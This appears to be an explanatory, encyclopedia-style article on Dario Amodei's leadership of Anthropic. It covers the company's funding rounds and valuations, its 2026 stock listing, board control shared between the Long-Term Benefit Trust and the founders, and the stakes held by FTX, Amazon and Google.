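# Dario Amodei's governance and fundraising record as Anthropic's chief executive

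## Why Anthropic needed capital and how it raised it, 2021 to 2026

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He was previously vice president of research at OpenAI. He and his sister Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The company's purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021, and held the largest stock market listing in history in November 2026.

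### Control, profit and the public purpose

People who invest on that scale expect a return, but whether they can also steer the company depends on who controls its board. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions, such as whether to sell new shares. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so an ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, meaning a proportional part of any dividends and of the price if someone buys the whole company. A company can also issue shares with only one of these rights, and Anthropic has issued both kinds. Investors sometimes get a board seat along with their shares. In 2023, for example, the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a funding round and its partner Yasmin Razavi became an Anthropic director.

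Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose quoted above. They can therefore turn down profit for the sake of that purpose, but the law does not specify how much, and a board that heavily favored returns could still say that it was balancing all three. Much therefore depends on who elects the directors, and at Anthropic a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them.

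### Why frontier models cost so much

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and pays for the chips, buildings and electricity before the model earns any revenue. Anthropic's founding team had earlier worked on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. That finding is a reason to raise money. If ten times the computing power reliably produces a better model, and competitors know this too, a developer that stops spending can expect to fall behind.

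Computing costs continue after training because Claude uses chips to answer every customer question. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in 68 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing power, according to company figures in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Investors covered the other 32 cents, along with salaries and other expenses. A year later, revenue had risen to $1.72 per dollar of computing, so by the time of the listing Anthropic no longer needed capital to cover a shortfall in computing costs.

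### Amodei's argument, and the objection to it

Anthropic needed capital to build frontier models, and Amodei's reason for building them has been that safety research requires them. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first round, he described the goal as research that would lead to "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and said the company expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term. Anthropic made the case for scale when it announced its second round, of $580 million, which it said would pay for large experimental infrastructure. Amodei said the company would examine the "unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". The reasoning is that some dangerous behaviour does not exist in small models, so researchers who only have small models cannot study it or test remedies.

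By the third round, in 2023, Anthropic was presenting products as part of its mission alongside research. It quoted Amodei describing the mission as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". Amodei has also argued that a company with leading models can set safety practices that its competitors then feel pressure to copy, which he calls a "race to the top". His tone was grander in a later video for buyers of the listed shares. *Anthropic's record-breaking IPO priced at $83 per share, higher than expected* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the video, in which he spoke of "an age of miracles" if the work goes right, and of the need to deal with the ways it could go wrong.

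The research argument shows that safety researchers need access to very capable models, but not that they need to train or sell the most capable model in the world. In principle, they could study other companies' models, if those companies let them. Amodei's case for competing at the frontier therefore also depends on the premise that others will build these systems at about the same speed whether or not Anthropic takes part. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone go faster, the safety research has to be worth more than the time lost.

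Critics reject that premise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that Anthropic warns of a race to self-improving AI while taking part in it.

Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document describing the company to buyers of its shares, lends this some support. After a close reading, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also thinks the document understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

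On Mowshowitz's reading of the same document, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow down alone, because a slowdown only helps if the whole industry joins. This is a coherent answer to the charge of hypocrisy, since one can think a race is bad and still think that dropping out achieves nothing. But every competitor can make the same argument, and it is hard to see what amount of spending it would ever rule out. The funding record shows how much Anthropic raised to compete and how quickly, but it cannot establish whether the company sped up the race.

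### The rounds

Private companies raise money in rounds, customarily labeled with letters. In each round, the company sells new shares at a price it usually negotiates with one or a few lead investors. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones.

The table covers only the rounds whose terms Anthropic announced, so it has a gap between 2023 and 2025, where Series D would be. Two of the dates come from other sources: *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), from Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented Spark, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025). ChainCatcher's *AI startup Anthropic completes $450 million Series C funding* (2023) gives the year of Series B.

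| Round | Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 28 May 2021 | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| Series B | 2022 | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Series C | 23 May 2023 | $450 million | Not announced | Spark Capital |
| Series E | 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads |
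| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |
| Stock market listing | Priced 18 November 2026 | $93.5 billion gross | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | Sold to the public through banks led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley |

Anthropic had few early backers, and several were individuals, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed. From 2025, large investment firms led the funding rounds, and the other investors came to include sovereign wealth funds.

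Anthropic's stated uses for the money also changed. It said Series E would fund next-generation systems, computing capacity, research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment, and international expansion. For Series F, Anthropic (2025) put business demand first and deeper safety research second. The Series G announcement (Anthropic, 2026) listed frontier research, product development and infrastructure, but not safety research. The Series H announcement (Anthropic, 2026) listed safety research first. One should not read too much into press releases, but there is a clear change from 2022, when Anthropic presented the whole round as a way to study safety.

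The seven lettered rounds in the table add up to about $112.7 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic raised before the listing at $141 billion. The difference includes Series D and money that Amazon and Google invested outside the lettered rounds.

### What the valuations mean

Series H investors paid $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so they bought roughly 6.7% of the company (65 divided by 965). The same calculation gives about 7.9% for Series G, 7.1% for Series F and 5.7% for Series E. Together the four rounds raised $111.5 billion and, ignoring any other shares issued along the way, reduced earlier shareholders' percentage stakes to about three quarters of their previous size. The Series H percentage is approximate partly because the $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, and that money may not have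 bought shares on the same terms.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion at Series E to $965 billion at Series H, a 15.7-fold increase in under fifteen months. Revenue growth explains most of this. Anthropic reports run-rate revenue, which usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. It was about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025, over $5 billion that August, $14 billion in February 2026 and over $47 billion in May. The valuation was about 37 times run-rate revenue at Series F, 27 times at Series G and 21 times at Series H. Investors were paying less for each dollar of sales as the valuation grew, which would be surprising if enthusiasm alone had driven the rise.

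At twenty-one times sales, investors are still betting on much more growth. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz calls this a disappointment, though it would be exceptional for almost any other company, and attributes it partly to a period in which OpenAI's models compared well with Anthropic's. Earlier investors had faced greater risk. Dina reports that investors at the venture firm Bessemer warned in an April 2024 memo that they stood to lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets.

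Anthropic kept raising money after its sales took off because of its computing commitments. Around the time of Series H, it signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Anthropic also signed an agreement with SpaceX for access to chips in its data centres. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

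By 2026, Anthropic held capital mainly to back its commitments to pay for computing power later, so the expense of training only partly explains why it needed the money. It had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the $800 billion it had committed. According to his other figures, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the money had arrived that year, leaving little time to spend it, but in its first five years the company had still used only about $10 billion more than it earned.

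### The listing

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, four days after Series H (Anthropic, 2026), and made the filing public on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). It had told investors to expect a price of $70 to $78 a share, which by its own reckoning valued the company at $1.4 trillion, but on 18 November it set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later it reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares sold for about $93.5 billion before bankers' fees and other costs (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. A separate private sale of shares to business partners raised another $26 billion.

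Dina, citing CNBC, puts Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion at the close on 20 November, in the first week of trading, when the shares stood at $88.91. Scaling that down to the offer price of $83 gives about $1.5 trillion. Both figures are fully diluted, so they count shares that employees and others have a right to receive as well as those already issued.

The share price fell to $73.85 in the following week, below the offer price, and then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December it reached a record $124.17 and fell back to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That is 38% above the offer price and implies a value of roughly $2 trillion.

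Anthropic cannot spend this extra value, because the money from shares traded on the exchange goes to the seller. The company gains only if it later sells more stock at the higher price. Anthropic would have had close to $250 billion before costs, counting its earlier cash and the proceeds of the listing and the private sale. That is less than a third of its computing commitments, and the rest will have to come from customers or investors.

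The share price doesn't measure safety either. It rose 44% from the November low to the close on the 30th, and no one thinks Claude's safety improved that much in a few days. Safety failures affect the price when they lead the company to lose customers, face lawsuits or lose permission to operate. Harm to everyone else doesn't, and the price hardly reflects the worst cases, because a shareholder who foresaw them couldn't profit from it. Dina notes that one analyst did list the end of humanity among the stock's risks.

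## Who can appoint and remove Anthropic's directors

Outside shareholders have very little power over Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the final prospectus divides control of the board's seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote. Whoever elects a director can normally also remove them.

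| Seats | Who elects the directors | Directors named in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust, through its Class T share | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one seat vacant on 7 October |
| Three | The general vote, in which the founders' Class F share has 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei; one director still unnamed in the September draft of the prospectus |

### The founders' vote and everyone else's

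The founders vote through the Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share. Like the Trust's Class T share, the Class F share carries no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock does not dilute it. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes, and each founder has pledged to give away 80%.

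Suppose an investor bought 10% of all Class A shares, the kind sold on the exchange. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the investor would have 4.99%. They would have no vote on the Trust's four seats. Even if every other Class A holder joined them against the founders, they would still lose. The founders' majority is larger than 50.1% because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any election "regardless of how they vote".

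Four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the result. A founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

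The board can dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and the four Trust directors could do so on their own if they agreed. They could not remove him as a director, and he would keep that seat as long as the Founder LLC supported him. The founders can also block some actions the Trust's directors might want, because under Delaware law a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation usually needs approval from both the board and the shareholders.

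Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. But Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the extra votes. Its stated reason was that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Most founders who keep control believe something similar, so the argument for treating Anthropic differently has to rest mainly on the Trust.

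### Why Anthropic created the Trust

The investment documents from Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023. Before then, the company redesigned the committee with outside lawyers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of those lawyers, describes the result as a novel arrangement. When the Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic created the Class T stock, gave it to the new Trust, and added a board seat for Series C and later investors.

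Anthropic explained its reasoning that September. Directors who answer only to shareholders have good reason to put returns first. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public harmed by its products may never have dealt with it. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities, and Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh those effects but gives the public no way to make them do so. The Trust was meant to provide that accountability by acting as a shareholder with a different aim.

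Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. For example, they might ensure that the company's leaders had incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the 2026 prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy.

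A trustee who thought a new model was too dangerous to release would therefore have to persuade management or the directors, or persuade the other trustees to replace directors. It isn't clear that the directors would have the last word. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a release. OpenAI's arrangements are clearer, at least on paper. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

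The Trust gets advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees have no veto of their own, but notice gives them time to act through their directors.

### When the Trust gained its majority

The Trust's power to appoint directors was to grow as Anthropic passed time and funding milestones, covering a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic reasoned that it might need to correct an experimental design, and that a young company works better with fewer parties to consult.

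The Trust was slow to use its rights to elect directors. Under a timetable made public in 2024, it could elect one of five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from that November. Yet Anthropic's website at one point listed only four directors, and the Trust had elected just one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps.

The Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner. It did not have four directors in office until 14 April, when it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement. The other three were Kreps, Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix) and Liddell (a former White House official). Anthropic had not said that the Trust chose Liddell, so loops inferred it by elimination.

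Kreps resigned on 22 May, so the Trust's actual majority lasted 38 days. loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and more than four months later the Trust had not replaced him. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Amodei and the two other directors elected by shareholders could therefore have outvoted the Trust's three.

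Anthropic was preparing the founders' new voting share during those same months. The Trust had the right to elect most of the board that summer but had not fully used it. Directors do not have to side with those who elected them, and it is not public whether the board ever split that way.

Zinner notes that since the listing, one of the Trust's four board seats has required an additional approval. Without that approval, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

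The board's nominating committee can also reportedly refuse a Trust choice in some circumstances and send the matter to a vote of employees, who hold Class E shares. This power would be a minor safeguard if it covered only candidates with a conflict of interest, but if the committee could refuse anyone it thought unsuitable, management would have a real say over the directors who are supposed to supervise it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally keep a senior executive off it by requiring independent members, but the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprinted Reuters report.

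### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and thinks the founders' role in choosing the first group could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

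Only one of the original five remains.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023, as chair |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | From 2023; had left by October 2026 |
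| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | From 2023; had left by October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Serving in October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since June or July 2026 (reports differ) |
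| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

Matheny left the Long-Term Benefit Trust to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Both reasons appear in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on AI Lab Watch. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls Anthropic's main competitor.

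Christiano was the only one of the first five trustees whose work was mainly research on AI alignment. The four trustees named in the prospectus come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, which is hard to reconcile with the current membership.

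There is a reasonable case for the newer trustees, whose main job is to judge people and institutions. Bernanke, as Anthropic pointed out when the Trust appointed him, ran a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. But to decide whether a danger from Claude justified replacing directors, the trustees would need someone to explain the danger, and many of the people best placed to do so work for Anthropic. The directors might not be able to help much, since the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and neither is an AI researcher.

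Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust (Anthropic, 2026) and left seven months later to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees can't own a stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who might later want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A waiting period between the two roles would be sensible even if that incentive never influenced Cuéllar.

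### What the Trust has done

Most of the Trust's known actions are appointments. It appointed Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and apparently Liddell to the board, and chose its own new members. The appointees are experienced people from outside Anthropic, and at least on paper the Trust could have removed any of the four directors. The trustees also advise management on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. They reportedly did so when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, only to selected users.

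That was the sort of decision Anthropic had in mind for the Trust in 2023. But it is weak evidence of the Trust's power, because management chose to restrict the model too. Stronger evidence would be a case where the trustees wanted something that Amodei and the other founders opposed, and no such case is public.

### Who can overrule the Trust

From the beginning, a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic called these provisions "failsafe" and justified them by saying that a first attempt at such a structure might go wrong.

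In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless, because shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Even if shareholders never use this power, the trustees may avoid decisions that they know could lead shareholders to abolish the Trust.

Defenders answer that formal control matters because Anthropic's executives may influence the trustees but cannot elect the Trust's directors themselves. The certificate of incorporation in force before the listing gives this some support, since loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. But the certificate could not settle the argument, because loops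 concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust must then lie in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Before the listing, shareholders reportedly needed 85% support to override the Trust. If that meant 85% of all voting shares, holders of just over 15% could have blocked an override by withholding their support. Outside investors would have had to agree almost unanimously and win over many of the founders and employees. Stein-Perlman was right that shareholders could override the Trust in principle, but that threshold would have made it very difficult for investors to do so over a disagreement about profits.

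The listing changed who can appoint and remove Anthropic's directors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. This fits Amodei's promise that investors would not override the company's mission, because investors no longer seem to be the main threat to the Trust. But it gives much of the power to overrule the Trust to the people who run the company, whom the Trust is supposed to check.

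Much would then depend on the employees. They might defend the Trust, since many people join Anthropic because of its stated mission. Their Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but employees who own other Anthropic stock would lose money if a safety decision lowered its price, and they also work for the founders. There is a precedent at OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so the two situations might not be alike, but OpenAI's employees did side with their chief executive against the board that oversaw him.

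Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone not bound by its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. In 2023, Anthropic considered those provisions insufficient without a Trust.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is public, and the pre-listing version is on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 7 October 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were still private. The Trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which loops warned might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. Such an obligation would matter more than most of the rules above, because the Trust's independence depends on its freedom to choose directors. loops asked Anthropic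 to publish both agreements.

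## What FTX, Amazon and Google received for their money

FTX, Amazon and Google each bought a claim on Anthropic's profits but got no vote or board seat. FTX supplied only money, and its bankruptcy estate sold the whole stake in 2024. Amazon and Google are strategic investors that also rent chips to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and develop models that compete with it. Their Anthropic shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price in November 2026.

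### FTX's $500 million

Sam Bankman-Fried put $500 million of FTX's money into Anthropic's second funding round, about 86% of the $580 million total. Blockworks' *Could FTX's Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?* dates the purchase to April 2022, though news reports often give 2021. The share count supports the later date. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists the second round at $11.23 a share, with a closing date of 28 April 2022. At that price $500 million buys about 44.5 million shares, the number FTX's estate later sold.

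In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety, but that there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's behaviour "turned out to be much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

Amodei therefore presents the limits as a precaution he took at the time. The terms fit that account, but he gave it three years later, after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic also sold non-voting shares to Amazon and Google, so it may have preferred not to give large investors votes. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic noticed red flags about Bankman-Fried and still took most of a funding round from him.

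The limits proved useful when FTX collapsed in November 2022, because its bankruptcy estate inherited the shares without a vote and so had no say in how Anthropic was run. Prosecutors at Bankman-Fried's trial said the $500 million had come from FTX's customers. According to Blockworks, they argued that any profit on Anthropic was irrelevant, because stealing money is a crime even if the thief hopes to repay it from a good investment.

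FTX's bankruptcy estate wanted cash for creditors. "We're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything", its lawyer told the court, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares. ATIC is linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and bought the shares more than a year before Amodei explained why he was seeking Gulf money. The trading firm Jane Street, where several leading FTX figures had once worked, spent about $100 million, and its head of quantitative research bought another $20 million for himself, according to Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds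 of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*.

About two months later the estate sold its last 15 million shares for $452 million. Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares in $450 Million Sale* names the venture capital fund G Squared as the largest buyer, with 4.5 million shares. Both sales were at about $30 a share, the price Notice gives for Anthropic's latest funding round at the time, so the estate did not sell at a discount. It received about $1.34 billion in total, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

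If FTX had kept its stake of nearly 8% for its creditors until the listing, the stake would have been worth at most about $83 billion at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value. Without dilution from later share issues, it would have been worth about $120 billion. FTX began with a reported 13.56%, which had already fallen to just under 8% by the time of the sale. The four rounds from March 2025 to May 2026 would have cut the stake by about a quarter, and the new shares sold at the listing by roughly another 8%, leaving at most 5.5% of the company. Shares issued to employees and lenders would have reduced it further.

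Comparing the $30 sale price with the $83 offer price leads to the opposite mistake. Dividing Anthropic's valuation by its share price gives about 600 million shares in early 2024 and 18 billion at the listing. New share issues cannot explain a thirtyfold increase, so the company must have split its shares, and each share FTX sold would have become many.

### What Amazon and Google paid

Amazon and Google have usually announced a maximum investment, part of which depended on later conditions. In September 2023, for example, Amazon promised up to $4 billion but paid $1.25 billion at first, according to *Why Anthropic's Founder Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*. In the table, Amazon's April 2026 terms come from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026), and Google's come from Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

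| Date | Investor | Commitment | Paid before the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 2023 | Google | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| By July 2025 | Google | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion on conditions | $10 billion |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion at once, up to $30 billion on conditions | About $20 billion |

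Amazon's payments add up to $18 billion, the total in its own accounts for June 2026 as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google's add up to about $23 billion. The last figure in the table is that total minus the $3 billion Google had invested by July 2025.

Google can make its $30 billion depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, while Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic published both contracts with its prospectus but blacked out the targets.

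Amazon's first $8 billion bought convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the $83 offer price, each dollar lent was worth roughly $40 of stock at the lower conversion price and $16 at the higher one.

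Amazon has converted only some of its notes, and converting all of them would give it 23.6% of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon can convert more only while its stake is no higher than 12%, and that it could have waived this limit for the listing but didn't. The limit therefore seems to serve Amazon's own purposes, and Anthropic can't rely on it to keep the stake small.

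### Class N shares and the private sale

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's issued shares and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. On the fully diluted count behind the $1.5 trillion valuation, Amazon owned about 10.7% and Google 9.8%. A similar difference in counting may explain how Amazon could own 14.6% despite a 12% limit.

Class N shares have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a buyer could therefore generally vote the 1.94 billion shares that Amazon cannot, though the founders would keep their voting majority however many Amazon sold.

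Since the listing, Amazon and Google have lost little by having no votes. If their shares had been Class A, their combined 28% would have carried about 14% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's seats. Votes would have given them more influence before the founders received their special share.

When Anthropic listed, it sold another 313 million Class N shares privately for $26 billion. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They paid $83 a share, the same as the public, but unlike the public they got no vote. Technopolis News reports that Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, which leaves about $6 billion for the other five. All seven make chips or memory, or rent out computing power, so some of the $26 billion will probably return to them as payment for hardware.

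Google's share purchase brought in less new money than it appears to. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google could buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offer price, but any purchase would reduce its remaining financing commitment by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google seems to have paid about $10 billion of its conditional $30 billion commitment before the listing, leaving about $20 billion. Buying the shares cut that to about $10 billion.

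Google therefore paid early the $10 billion it had already promised to invest if Anthropic met revenue targets. This helped Anthropic, which got the money immediately, but it didn't raise the maximum Google could end up investing. Only about $16 billion of the private sale went beyond what the buyers had already offered to invest.

### Influence without votes

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes both sums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus.

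A common objection to such deals is that the money goes in a circle. A cloud company invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on that company's chips, and the cloud company reports higher sales and a more valuable stake. The stakes have certainly made the cloud companies' accounts look better. Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg.

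Circular financing seems to explain only part of these deals. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, including the private sale, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion on their services. If Anthropic spent all of that investment on their services, it would cover 22% of the minimum, and the rest would have to come from customers and other investors. Outside firms also led the 2026 funding rounds, so Amazon and Google did not set the value of their own stakes.

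Broadcom's arrangement is closer to truly circular financing. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chips, and no cash changes hands when Anthropic issues them. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent becomes about $1.09 billion of debt after a year. Broadcom gets a customer that might not have been able to pay for the chips yet, but it takes the loss if Anthropic never can.

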